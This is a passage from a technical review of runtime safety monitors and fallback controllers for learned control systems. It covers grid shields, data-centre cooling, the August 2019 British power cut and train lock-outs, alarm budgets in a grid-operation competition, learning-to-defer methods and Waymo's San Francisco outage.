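Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in Grid2Op. It simulates each proposed command one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit. The agent then does nothing for that step. On the 14-substation grid, with a line forced out of service and runs capped at 200 steps (less than 17 hours), the averages over 20 runs were:

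| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Rejected commands per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, but it didn't provide safety as Malik describes it, an invariant that holds whatever the policy does. The average peak was 1.14, well above the limit the shield was meant to enforce, probably because the shield doesn't test the action it substitutes. After an outage, another line may already be overloaded, and doing nothing leaves it overloaded.

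The two-level controller triggered the shield only once in four runs, so its success must have come mostly from something other than the shield. Its only options were to do nothing or disconnect a line, and with so few rejections, it had probably learned to do nothing most of the time. Malik gives no do-nothing result to compare it with. In the tests described earlier, a 14-substation grid without forced outages lasted at least 847 steps when left alone.

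On a larger grid, all four versions survived all 200 steps, including the one with neither a shield nor a second level, so that test cannot show what the shield adds. Malik nevertheless counts it as support for the combined design. The paper still contains an instruction to replace its placeholder figures, so it is best read as a draft.

### More than one fallback

Jäger and colleagues' 2026 design keeps several fallbacks, so no single one has to be good at everything. The learned controller may continue as long as at least one of them could still recover. They used two versions of the same path-following rule: a slow one that can recover from a larger set of states, and a faster one that can recover from a smaller set. The slow one can take over first and pass control to the faster one once the robot is closer to its path.

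The regions also depend on the situation, because a robot that can recover on a straight path may not recover in a tight bend. Jäger and colleagues computed a separate region in advance for each range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop per fallback. While driving, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the states that lie in every region that could apply. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

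They ran 1,000 simulations per configuration and reversed the learned controller's steering for three seconds in each. The "learned" controller in this test was a copy of the path-following rule, so only the fault made it dangerous. The robot never left its one-metre limit. With both fallbacks available, it could stray 0.44 metres on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for each fallback alone, which is a modest gain for the extra complexity. The method also worked on a system with only two state variables, and a grid has hundreds.

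### Letting the safe part use learned information

A fallback with little information about its surroundings has to be cautious. Bansal and colleagues studied a car whose safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a simple geometric method. On its own, the layer brakes to a full stop for any close obstacle because it can't determine which lane the obstacle is in. The researchers gave the layer the lane boundaries that the learned driving system detects, so it brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the throttle for those in the next lane.

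In a driving simulator, the learned system was made to miss an obstacle, with ten runs per design. When the obstacle stood in the car's lane, the system crashed every time without a safety layer and never crashed with either version of the layer. When the obstacle stood in the next lane, no design crashed, but the car completed only one route in ten with the original safety layer, compared with seven in ten when the layer had lane information.

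Before overriding a command, the safety layer can also send the learned planner the limit that the command broke and request another proposal. In a separate simulator, this let the car complete 29 of 39 routes. But the second attempt takes time. In the worked example, an extra 0.1 seconds lowers the switching level from 1.115 to 0.963.

### Google's cooling plants

The best-known fallback in service is in Google's data centres, where a program first recommended cooling settings to operators and later set them directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how a command reaches the plant. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. It then sends the chosen action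 from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits.

If the learned controller violates a safety limit anyway, the plant automatically moves to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. Operators can also end learned control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules. In Simplex terms, waiting for a violation is acceptable only if the limits lie well inside the recoverable region. Google gave up some savings to keep the controller within a narrow operating range.

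The transfer is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the plant. It therefore has to start earlier, and designers need to allow for this in the switching rule. If the fallback in the worked example moved from u = 1 to u = −1 evenly over half a second, it would have to start by x = 0.76 instead of 1.115.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a much more detailed account of a closely related system. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane adapted the data-centre method to a university campus and a mixed-use building. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on later measurements. It could guarantee the first kind by never considering a forbidden command. For the second kind it needed a prediction, and it kept only commands that satisfied

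μ + ασ ≤ limit

where μ is the average prediction of several neural networks, σ measures how much they disagree, and α sets the caution. From up to 100,000 candidates, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, also adjusted for disagreement. When no candidate passes, the existing rules take over, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules instead of the learned controller to set the number of running chillers, because starting or stopping a chiller has effects that last for hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

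Over three months at each site, the learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one and 13 per cent less at the other than Trane's rules, which Trane had tuned beforehand. The two controllers alternated daily, so they ran in similar weather. This is better evidence than the 30 per cent saving that Gamble and Gao report for the data centres, which was measured against the same plants' past performance.

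Later accounts add some cautions but little detail. The 2026 economics survey counts the two building trials as reinforcement learning but not the data centres, because it found no public primary source showing that Google's controller there was more than predictive control, though Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The distinction hardly matters for the fallback, since both kinds of controller rely on neural networks that may predict wrongly. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable, and that the industry still cites Google's figure of up to 40 per cent from 2016. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the plants went back to their rules. A prospective user would learn more about the fallback from that number than from any savings figure.

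### Faulty inputs and wrong models

A fallback offers little protection if it depends on the same faulty sensor as the learned controller. Suppose the sensor in the worked example reads 0.3 too low. The monitor switches when the reading is 1.115, but the true deviation is 1.415, and half a second of the worst command takes the deviation to 2.39. If the sensor is stuck at a harmless value, the monitor never switches. Luo and colleagues found stuck sensors, physically impossible readings, and temperature sensors whose readings had drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors.

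Bansal and colleagues prove a related rule for learned information. The safety layer must not use the output of any function that also feeds the component whose errors it guards against. If a shared learned preprocessing step failed, it would cause errors in both the obstacle detector and the safety layer. They allow the safety layer to use lane detection because lane detection neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Their definition still lets two functions count as independent when they share an input. In their test, both outputs came from one driving network with the same cameras and laser scanner. Their analysis assumes that no sensor fails, and their tests also assume that lane detection is correct.

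The monitor should have at least one measurement that the learned controller doesn't use, and it should treat a frozen or missing reading from any sensor as a reason to switch to the fallback. The fallback for that case has to work without that sensor. In a cooling plant, it could be a fixed setting with plenty of spare capacity.

An error in the model is harder to notice, because every check still passes. If the true growth rate in the example is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the fallback can recover only from deviations below 1.67. Switching at 1.115 is then too late, because half a second of the worst command takes the deviation to 2.09.

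Jäger and colleagues saw this happen on their real robot. Looking one control period ahead had been enough in the simulation that matched their model, but on the real machine, with wheel slip and slower motors, the robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 metres from its path, although the limit was one metre. Looking ten periods ahead was enough for each fallback alone. With both available, the robot still broke the limit in three of 43 interventions, so a second fallback can add risk as well as room. With 15 periods, the largest deviation was below 0.7 metres in every test. For a final drive on an urban track with a learned controller, they chose 12 periods, which they had not tried on the test circuits. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in all three runs, an encouraging result from a small sample.

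The monitor can also check the wrong thing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a simulated car with faulty commands that were harmless in traffic but made it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden zone or run out of fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as with no monitor. Checking for current violations of the mission rules detected 41 per cent of the faults but did not raise the completion rate, because the warning usually came too late. Predicting whether the car could still complete the mission raised the completion rate to 73 per cent.

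### Switching too often, too early or never

If the same threshold triggers both handing over and handing back, the two controllers can alternate, just as a single threshold made the controller split and restore a substation repeatedly. The combination can be unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Jäger and colleagues' 2025 design requires a minimum time under the fallback, and their 2026 design returns control only inside a smaller region around the target. Equipment can also limit switching. In Luo and colleagues' plants, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so a fallback that restarts chillers at every switch would soon reach that limit.

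Designers who fear a late switch tend to add margins for delay, sensor error, disturbances and model error. Each margin may be reasonable, but together they can leave the learned controller almost no room to act. The original safety layer in Bansal and colleagues' car was safe, but the car finished only one route in ten. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the limits sometimes conflicted and no command could satisfy them all. The team also noticed that Trane's rules produced actions that the limits denied to the learned controller, and worked with Trane to relax those limits.

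A margin that is too wide may go unnoticed because it causes no accident. The monitor should log the share of time each controller is in control and the reason for every switch. If a learned controller saves 10 per cent of energy while it runs but runs only 30 per cent of the time, the plant saves 3 per cent, which may not pay for the monitor.

If a learned controller runs for a year without trouble, its fallback goes unused. In that time, someone may have replaced a pump, changed a limit or let a password expire, so the fallback may no longer work as designed. In the worked example, if the fallback's actuator has lost a fifth of its strength, the fallback can recover only from deviations below 1.6, but the monitor still lets the deviation approach 2 before the fallback takes effect.

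Luo and colleagues avoided this unintentionally, because they alternated the controllers daily to make the comparison fair. The rules ran the plant every second day, so any fault in them would have shown up quickly. A permanent installation could also switch regularly, though less often, at times when a failure would do little harm. Like the do-nothing tests, these drills should start from conditions that the learned controller has created, such as a nearly empty cold-water tank.

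## Return to normal operation after a fallback

A fallback controller that takes over in time makes the system safe but doesn't return it to normal. Substations may still be split, a tank may be half empty, and the learned controller is idle. A recovery policy must specify what condition to return to, what steps to take, who authorises each step, and when the learned controller may act again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional Simplex design the fallback keeps control forever once it takes over, and that few researchers had worked on switching back to the learned controller.

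### Trains that stopped safely and stayed stopped

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. Within the next minute and a half, a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators failed, and the British grid's frequency fell from 50 hertz to 48.8. Relays disconnected over a million customers to stop the fall. The frequency was back to 50 hertz within five minutes, but the last customers didn't have power again until 45 minutes after the strike. The power cut involved only conventional automation, so applying its lessons to learned controllers is an inference.

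The trains that caused most of the disruption never lost their power supply. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) says the supply frequency was below 49 hertz for about 33 seconds. The relevant standard allows the frequency to fall to 47 hertz, but a note in it allows trains to disconnect their motors below 49. Siemens had programmed its Class 700 and 717 commuter trains to do so, and they shut down within 0.2 seconds, while most other trains kept running.

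Siemens told the regulator that the motors were originally designed to stop below 49 hertz and restart automatically above 49.5 hertz. On the day, none of the affected trains restarted automatically. Drivers could restart trains running older software with a battery reset, which took about ten minutes. Trains running a newer version went into a permanent lock-out that only a technician with a laptop could clear.

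Siemens had introduced the permanent lock-out because drivers were using the same reset for many kinds of fault, often without knowing the cause, and could have restored power to a damaged component and started a fire. It drew up a list of faults that only a technician could clear, and included low supply frequency. But as the Office of Rail and Road understood it, the low-frequency shutdown protects signalling circuits from interference and is necessary only while the frequency is out of range, so an automatic restart would have been safe. Siemens accepted that low frequency should not have caused a permanent lock-out.

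The train operator's own review, in National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), reports that about 60 trains shut down and about 30 of them needed a technician, whereas the regulator counted 29 locked-out trains, 22 of which needed a technician. By either count, the 17 technicians immediately available were too few. The operator mobilised 24 more within the hour, but the trains were scattered and some were hard to reach.

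Stranded trains blocked the lines into two London terminals. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) lists 371 cancelled services, 220 part-cancelled and 873 delayed. According to the committee's interim report, *GB Power System Disruption* (2019), some trains ended the day in the wrong place, which disrupted services the next morning. Delays continued into Sunday, two days after a half-minute dip in grid frequency. Ofgem, the energy regulator, concludes in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) that automatic resets would have prevented all this.

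Other equipment that stopped that afternoon had very different ways back:

| What stopped | What restarted it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The power line that lightning struck | An automatic switch | 20 seconds |
| Trains with older software | The driver | About 10 minutes for the reset |
| Disconnected customers | Local networks, on the system operator's instruction | Up to 45 minutes |
| Trains with newer software | A technician | However long one took to arrive |
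| An oil refinery | Its staff, in stages | Several weeks to full operation |

Most faults on a power line struck by lightning are brief, so the owner lets the line reconnect automatically. The refinery also stopped safely, but large process units are complicated to restart. Designers should therefore count restart time among the drawbacks of every stop.

The permanent lock-out might have been tolerable for a fault inside one train, but low frequency affects every train at once. Learned controllers could also fail together. If forty buildings use the same controller and the same weather service, a faulty forecast could stop all forty controllers. If each reset needs an engineer on site, the number of engineers limits how quickly the controllers can restart.

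### Who authorises each step

An automatic return can also come too early. National Grid ESO, which ran the British system, instructed the local networks to reconnect customers between 17:05 and 17:16, after the frequency had recovered. Two networks had already reconnected some customers without waiting for the instruction, because of how their operational systems were configured. Reconnecting customers adds load, and Ofgem found that these early reconnections could have jeopardised the recovery. The Hornsea wind farm also began restarting two of its three sections without coordinating with the system operator, which was replacing the lost generation.

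A local program can't detect whether the rest of the grid is ready for more load or generation. It can reasonably restore a setting that affects only its own equipment, but it needs approval from whoever can see the whole system before taking steps that affect other equipment. The policy should also name the person responsible for each manual step and require an alarm if the step is overdue, since people forget. Before the North American blackout of 2003, nobody turned an analysis tool back on after a repair.

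### What to return to

The obvious configuration to return to is the original one, which operators know and engineers have studied. Returning to it improved results by about seven points in Lehna and colleagues' tests, and *RL2Grid* also found it useful on larger grids. It may be unavailable after a fault, though, if it relies on a line that is now out of service.

Most grid controllers restore one substation at a time and check each step in a simulator. This is cautious, but it can get stuck. Suppose the fallback has split substations A and B, and the rule allows a restoration only if the peak loading stays below 0.80:

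| Layout | Peak loading |
|---|---|
| Both split | 0.76 |
| Only A restored | 0.97 |
| Only B restored | 0.84 |
| Both restored | 0.77 |

Neither possible first step passes, so the grid stays split even though the original layout would be fine. A program that considers the whole sequence of steps could restore B first and accept 0.84 for five minutes. Before doing so, it should check that the grid would survive losing a line during that time.

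*HUGO* offers a wider choice with its list of 500 target layouts. It ran a greedy controller through many simulated scenarios, counted how long the grid stayed in each layout while the controller did nothing, and kept the most frequent layouts. The reasoning was that a layout which needs no correction for a long time is probably robust.

They tested this on a 118-substation grid with 52 week-long scenarios and 20 seeds:

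| Controller | Mean score | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 229 steps (0.8 days) |
| Learned agent, acting above ρ = 0.85 | 33.07 | 806 steps (2.8 days) |
| Learned agent, acting above ρ = 0.95 | 37.13 | 988 steps (3.4 days) |
| The agent acting above 0.95, plus 500 targets | 41.26 | 1,232 steps (4.3 days) |

The targets added about four points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Acting earlier can't explain the gain, because the agent with the lower threshold did worse. Of the 50 targets the controller used most often, most differ from the original layout at only one or two substations, and none differ at more than four. A short list of layouts close to the original might therefore provide much of the benefit.

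*HUGO* uses its targets to prevent overloads, and nobody has tested them as layouts to return to after a fallback. Such tests should start from layouts that a failing controller left. The published procedure completes all the switches for one target before it considers anything new. A line could trip partway through a recovery, so the program should simulate the remaining switches again after each one.

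### Recovery RL: training a policy for the way back

The steps back can also come from training. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave a robot two policies, one that pursues the task and one that only steers away from danger. A learned estimate of risk decides between them at every step:

Q(s, a) = P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …

Here Pₜ is the probability that the robot first breaks a constraint t steps after taking action a in state s, and γ is again a discount factor. If Q for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold ε, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead. The recovery policy learns to choose actions that make Q small.

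Together, γ and ε determine how early the recovery starts. For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, a violation that is certain to happen in 12 steps gives Q = 0.28, so the task policy continues. At 11 steps, Q is 0.31 and the recovery policy takes over. On a grid with five-minute steps, that would be 55 minutes before the violation.

The risk estimate and the recovery policy are both first trained on recorded violations. The researchers produced some of these by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. In one task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. For a grid, the violations would have to come from a simulator.

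When the recovery policy overrides the task policy's proposed action, the task policy has to learn from the outcome as if its own proposal had caused it. Without this relabelling, the task policy didn't learn which proposals would trigger a recovery, and it rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze or lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, and on a surgical robot that had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Measured by successes per violation during training, the method did 2 to 20 times better than the next best one in simulation and 3 times better on the real robot, where they ran each method three times. More successes can raise this ratio even if violations don't fall, so a grid operator would also need the number of violations.

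In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The risk had been detected, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. One suggestion is to call a human supervisor in such cases, which helps only if there is still time to act.

Later work tries to make the return more reliable. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains the main policy to favour states from which the recovery policy succeeds. On a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy, 91.3 per cent of recoveries succeeded, compared with 70.4 per cent for a version without this feature. On two other robots, recovery was already reliable and the success rate hardly changed. Across the tests, the robots needed recovery 2.1 to 4.2 times less often. These figures come from one training run per case.

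*SEVI* (2026) trains its recovery policy on recordings of people guiding a robot out of near-failure states, 150 for each simulated task and 200 on real hardware. Infrastructure operators may already have similar examples in their logs of past restorations, though probably far fewer.

### When the learned controller may act again

Recovery RL uses the same threshold to take control from the task policy and to return it, so the task policy can regain control one step after losing it. That may suit a robot in training, but on infrastructure it can lead to repeated switching. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) instead models the condition for restarting the main controller separately from the condition for stopping it.

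The learned controller should stop and restart at different levels, as with splitting and restoring a substation. On a grid where the fallback takes over at a peak loading of 0.95, the learned controller might return only when the loading falls below 0.80. But the low reading must not depend on emergency measures. If the fallback has disconnected a factory to relieve a line, the program should simulate the grid with the factory reconnected before it treats the line as safe.

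A minimum waiting time reduces the risk that the controller resumes just before a second disturbance. On 9 August 2019, the frequency stopped falling at 49.1 hertz and began to recover. About a minute after the lightning strike, a gas turbine tripped and the frequency fell again, to 48.8 hertz. A controller that had returned at the first sign of improvement would have been in control during the second fall. The wait should be long enough for delayed relays to open and for a new N-1 check to finish. If the controller has to stop again soon after returning, the cause is probably still there, and a person should approve the next return.

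The operator should also know why the controller stopped. Ofgem criticised the system operator for letting Hornsea return to service before the full analysis was complete. The wind farm's voltage control had already been unstable ten minutes before the lightning, though nothing shut down then, and its owner installed a software update the next day. But a diagnosis can take a long time, and five months later nobody had explained the conflicting speed sensor readings that had stopped the gas power station's steam turbine.

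Requiring a full diagnosis after every stop would repeat the mistake with the trains. If an external cause, such as a brief loss of data, has ended, the controller can return automatically after the waiting time. If a sensor failed, someone has to repair it first. If the controller itself proposed a dangerous command, engineers should replay the logged inputs in a simulator to find out why, and keep the controller out of similar situations until they know. Phan and colleagues propose retraining the controller while the fallback runs the system. This may correct the fault, but the old test results don't cover the retrained controller.

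After a dangerous command or a retraining, the controller should first spend a trial period only advising. Engineers compare its proposals with what the operator or the fallback did, and simulate both. A short trial is weak evidence of safety. At one decision every five minutes, a day contains 288 proposals. Even if none is harmful and the decisions are independent, the upper 95 per cent limit on the rate of harmful proposals is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions, so the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, or three harmful commands a day. Most proposals will also be to do nothing on a quiet grid, which tests the controller very little. Replaying the incident and many variations of it provides much more relevant evidence in less time.

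An advisory trial also can't show how the controller handles the consequences of its own commands, because someone else is choosing the commands. When the controller regains control, it should therefore start with small, reversible actions while the fallback stays ready to take over.

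## Decide when the controller should call a human

When neither the learned controller nor its fallback can handle a problem, an operator has to step in. A call is useless if it leaves the operator too little time to act. But a controller that calls at every sign of trouble wears out its operators, and after enough false alarms they stop taking its calls seriously.

In an earlier example, a line's loading rises by 0.01 every five minutes. If the operator needs 35 minutes' warning before the line reaches its limit, the controller has to call at ρ = 0.93. At 0.95, a common activation threshold, only 25 minutes are left. The controller would therefore have to call before it is allowed to act, about a problem it will probably solve by itself.

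### The 2021 competition put a price on attention

The organisers of the power network competitions turned this trade-off into a score, which Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. About 100 people took part. Their controllers ran a simulated grid, divided into three regions, through 24 week-long scenarios, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. At any step, a controller could raise an alarm that named one region. An attention budget limited how often:

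- Each alarm costs 1 unit.
- The budget regains 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3.
- With less than 1 unit left, the controller cannot raise an alarm.

A controller that raises three alarms in a row has to wait about 16 hours before it can raise another. Even if it starts the week with a full budget, it can raise at most 13 alarms that week.

The controller earned 100 alarm points for a week without a blackout, however many alarms it had raised. If there was a blackout, the alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before it, ideally at 35 minutes. A later alarm left too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one was too vague. The controller lost 200 points if it raised no alarm inside that window, and a third of the points if it named the wrong region. If several alarms fell inside the window, only the best one counted. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total and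 the operating score the rest.

Suppose a controller raises an alarm 40 minutes before a blackout and names the wrong region. The formula printed in the paper is

score = 100 × (1 − |t − 35| / 25) × F

where t is the number of minutes between alarm and blackout, and F is 1 for the right region and about two thirds for a wrong one. This gives 100 × 0.8 × ⅔, or about 53 points. The paper's results table, however, lists 64 points for an alarm 40 minutes ahead. That is what the formula gives if the fraction is squared:

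100 × (1 − 0.2²) × ⅔ = 64

The other scores in the table also fit the squared version, so the competition probably used it. That version penalizes small timing errors less, so an alarm 45 minutes ahead in the right region earns 84 points instead of 60.

### What the best entries managed

The two best controllers each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner warned usefully in 5 of its 8 failures and the runner-up in 4 of 8. A difference of one scenario is weak evidence about which was better at warning, but both gave no useful warning of a large share of their blackouts. In six of the seven failures without a useful warning, the warning came only ten minutes ahead, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes ahead.

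Both controllers were poor at naming the region. Under the squared formula, only one of their nine useful warnings had a score that fit the right region, while guessing among three regions would have gotten about three right. An operator who trusted these alarms would usually have looked in the wrong place first.

The winner and runner-up differed more in how they used their attention budgets. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day and its budget was below 1 unit for 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.78 alarms a day and 10 per cent of the time for the runner-up. The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions that would clear an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up looked one action ahead and reacted to almost every overload, although it had a learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate.

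A controller that calls a human too readily can be left unable to call again, as happened one evening in a January scenario. The runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, then had no budget to call anyone while it made a long series of switches that took the grid far from its original layout. The winner got through the same evening with four actions. It lost the grid near the end of that week, but it still had enough budget to warn 20 minutes ahead.

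Alarms account for about six of the ten points between first and second place. Some of the good timing was luck, though. Marot and colleagues found that in two scenarios the controllers' last alarms came at about the right moment because the controllers had run out of alarm budget. With more budget, they would probably have raised another alarm later.

The operator in this competition was imaginary, and an alarm changed nothing on the grid. The results therefore measure how well a controller predicts its own failure, not whether a person could have prevented it. The organisers chose the 35 minutes and expected to adjust it. In the Balkans in 2024, about 15 minutes passed between the first short circuit and the collapse. Under the competition's scoring, a call at the first short circuit that named the right region would have earned 36 points. To make that call, the controller would have had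 to recognise how serious the loss of one line was.

### Why a more capable controller gives less warning

Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on two controllers. One did nothing, and the other was an expert system that simulated many actions before choosing one. Neither completed any of the 24 scenarios, so there were 24 blackouts to warn of for each controller.

| Alarm rule | Useful warnings, do-nothing agent | Useful warnings, expert agent |
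|---|---|---|
| Alarm if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Also alarm if the simulated loss of one more line causes a large overload | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The gap under the first rule could be due to chance, but the gap under the second is harder to explain that way. The second rule, the better of the two, also waits a set time between alarms. It nearly solved the problem for the controller that does nothing, but almost half of the expert system's blackouts still came without an alarm.

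An overload that follows an outage is nearly certain to cause a blackout if nobody corrects it, so the overload is a good warning. The expert system clears many of these overloads, but each one it clears still triggers a false alarm that uses up budget. Most of the remaining blackouts are ones the expert system could not prevent, and some follow the sudden loss of a line too quickly for an alarm based on current conditions to come ten minutes ahead.

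An alarm at every overload becomes less reliable as the controller gets better at preventing blackouts. Suppose a grid has 20 overloads after outages, and 16 would end in a blackout if nobody acted. The alarm would correctly predict a blackout 80 per cent of the time. If a controller prevents 14 of those blackouts, only two remain, and the same alarm is right 10 per cent of the time. The grid is much safer, but operators would have good reason to ignore the alarm.

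Engineers therefore have to retest the alarm rule every time they improve the controller. A good rule should also account for what the controller can still do, as the winner's rule did by searching for a remedy before raising an alarm. For sudden failures, the controller has to call a human before anything is overloaded, if the next outage would be unmanageable. Such calls will usually look unnecessary afterwards, because the next outage usually doesn't happen.

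### Learning to defer

Research on learning to defer treats a call as a choice between two decision-makers. Let m be the probability that the controller's decision is right in the current situation, h the probability that the operator's decision would be right, and c the cost of the operator's time as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. The expected cost is lowest if the controller leaves the decision to the operator whenever

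h − m > c

In its simplest form, the field's central result is that a controller should call a human operator when the expected harm the call prevents is greater than the harm of the call itself. If a call is 1 per cent as bad as an error and the controller is right 97 per cent of the time in a given kind of situation, the call is worthwhile when the operator is right 99 per cent of the time, but not when the operator is right only 97.5 per cent of the time.

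Low confidence alone is not enough reason for the controller to call a human operator, who may do no better. Baidu's 2020 controller survived one outage through long combinations of switches, and calling an operator then would have helped little. In the later attack, a call could probably have saved the grid.

The rule assumes that engineers can estimate both probabilities, that the operator answers immediately and that every call carries the same penalty. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) observes that most work assumes one model and one human, and learns the rule beforehand from labelled cases and recorded human decisions. To collect this data for a grid, engineers would need to put operators and the controller through the same simulated emergencies, including rare ones. They would not have to retrain the controller, because some methods keep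 the model fixed and learn only when to defer.

The estimate of m is the weak point. A controller that is wrong but confident does not call the operator, even though a call matters most then. The monitor that switches to the fallback should therefore also be able to call the operator.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) drops the assumption that every call costs the same. A deferred question joins a queue, so the cost of asking depends on how many others are waiting. In the example above, the operator's better judgement is worth 2 per cent of the cost of an error and the call costs 1 per cent. If each minute of waiting costs another 0.2 per cent, a five-minute queue removes the remaining benefit. The paper compares its method with the best policy that faces the same queue, whereas an earlier benchmark used expected arrival and service rates and assumed that people look at each accepted case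 immediately.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how human accuracy changes with the amount of work already done. Its method chooses who decides each case so as to maximise accuracy while keeping the human's workload between a lower and an upper limit. The competition's attention budget has only an upper limit. A lower limit may also be useful in a control room, because operators who rarely intervene lose practice.

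These methods come mainly from prediction tasks such as classifying images, where one case does not affect the next. On a grid, a wrong command changes the situation the controller faces at its next decision, and some mistakes cannot be corrected.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which before trying one. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent may be stuck with low reward after its first attempt.

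Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor for help at any step. The mentor then shows what they would do in that situation. The agent asks when its situation is unlike those it has learned about, and otherwise follows an ordinary learning method. It needs a measure of distance between situations to judge which ones are unfamiliar.

In their main result, Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists for which the number of questions and the regret both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. Regret is the total reward by which the agent falls short of a mentor starting from the same place. The agent therefore asks less and less often, and its average shortfall per step approaches zero, even though some mistakes are irreversible and it started with no knowledge of its surroundings. If the number of questions were the square root of T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times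 in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in the first million, so the rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, though less reliably the more the situations differ. It also assumes that the mentor is available at every step and answers before the agent acts. The agent learns to do about as well as the mentor, so if the mentor performs poorly, the agent may too.

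The learning time is a bigger obstacle. The bound on regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the average regret therefore takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times as many with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. This is a worst case, and a real grid may vary in fewer ways than it has sensors. Still, with hundreds of measurements, the theorem gives a grid operator no usable guarantee.

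Unlike the competition's alarm rules, it does treat a new situation as a reason to call a human. For example, a grid with three lines out for maintenance and an unusual flow from a neighbouring country may have no overload, and every prediction may look fine, but the controller has never trained on anything similar. Since an operator cannot answer within one step, the controller should check whether the conditions forecast for the next hour are new, as well as the present ones.

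Unfamiliar conditions also tend to affect many controllers at once, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco. Neither the theorem nor the simple deferral rule accounts for this.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo runs self-driving cars whose software is based largely on machine learning. When the software is uncertain, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who gives advice but does not steer the car or watch it continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

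On that Saturday, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But at some junctions, the software sent a human assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer.

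The company's filing with the state regulator (Waymo (2026)) and the city's own, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), together show how the evening went:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First traffic lights go dark; the cars cope for several hours |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
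| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stationary Waymo car on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, though some news reports mistakenly counted more than 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some stops had causes other than unanswered requests, such as ordinary congestion, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were due to those requests.

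People trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At the substation where the outage had started, firefighters moved a car themselves. One city bus or tram waited 41 minutes behind a stopped car.

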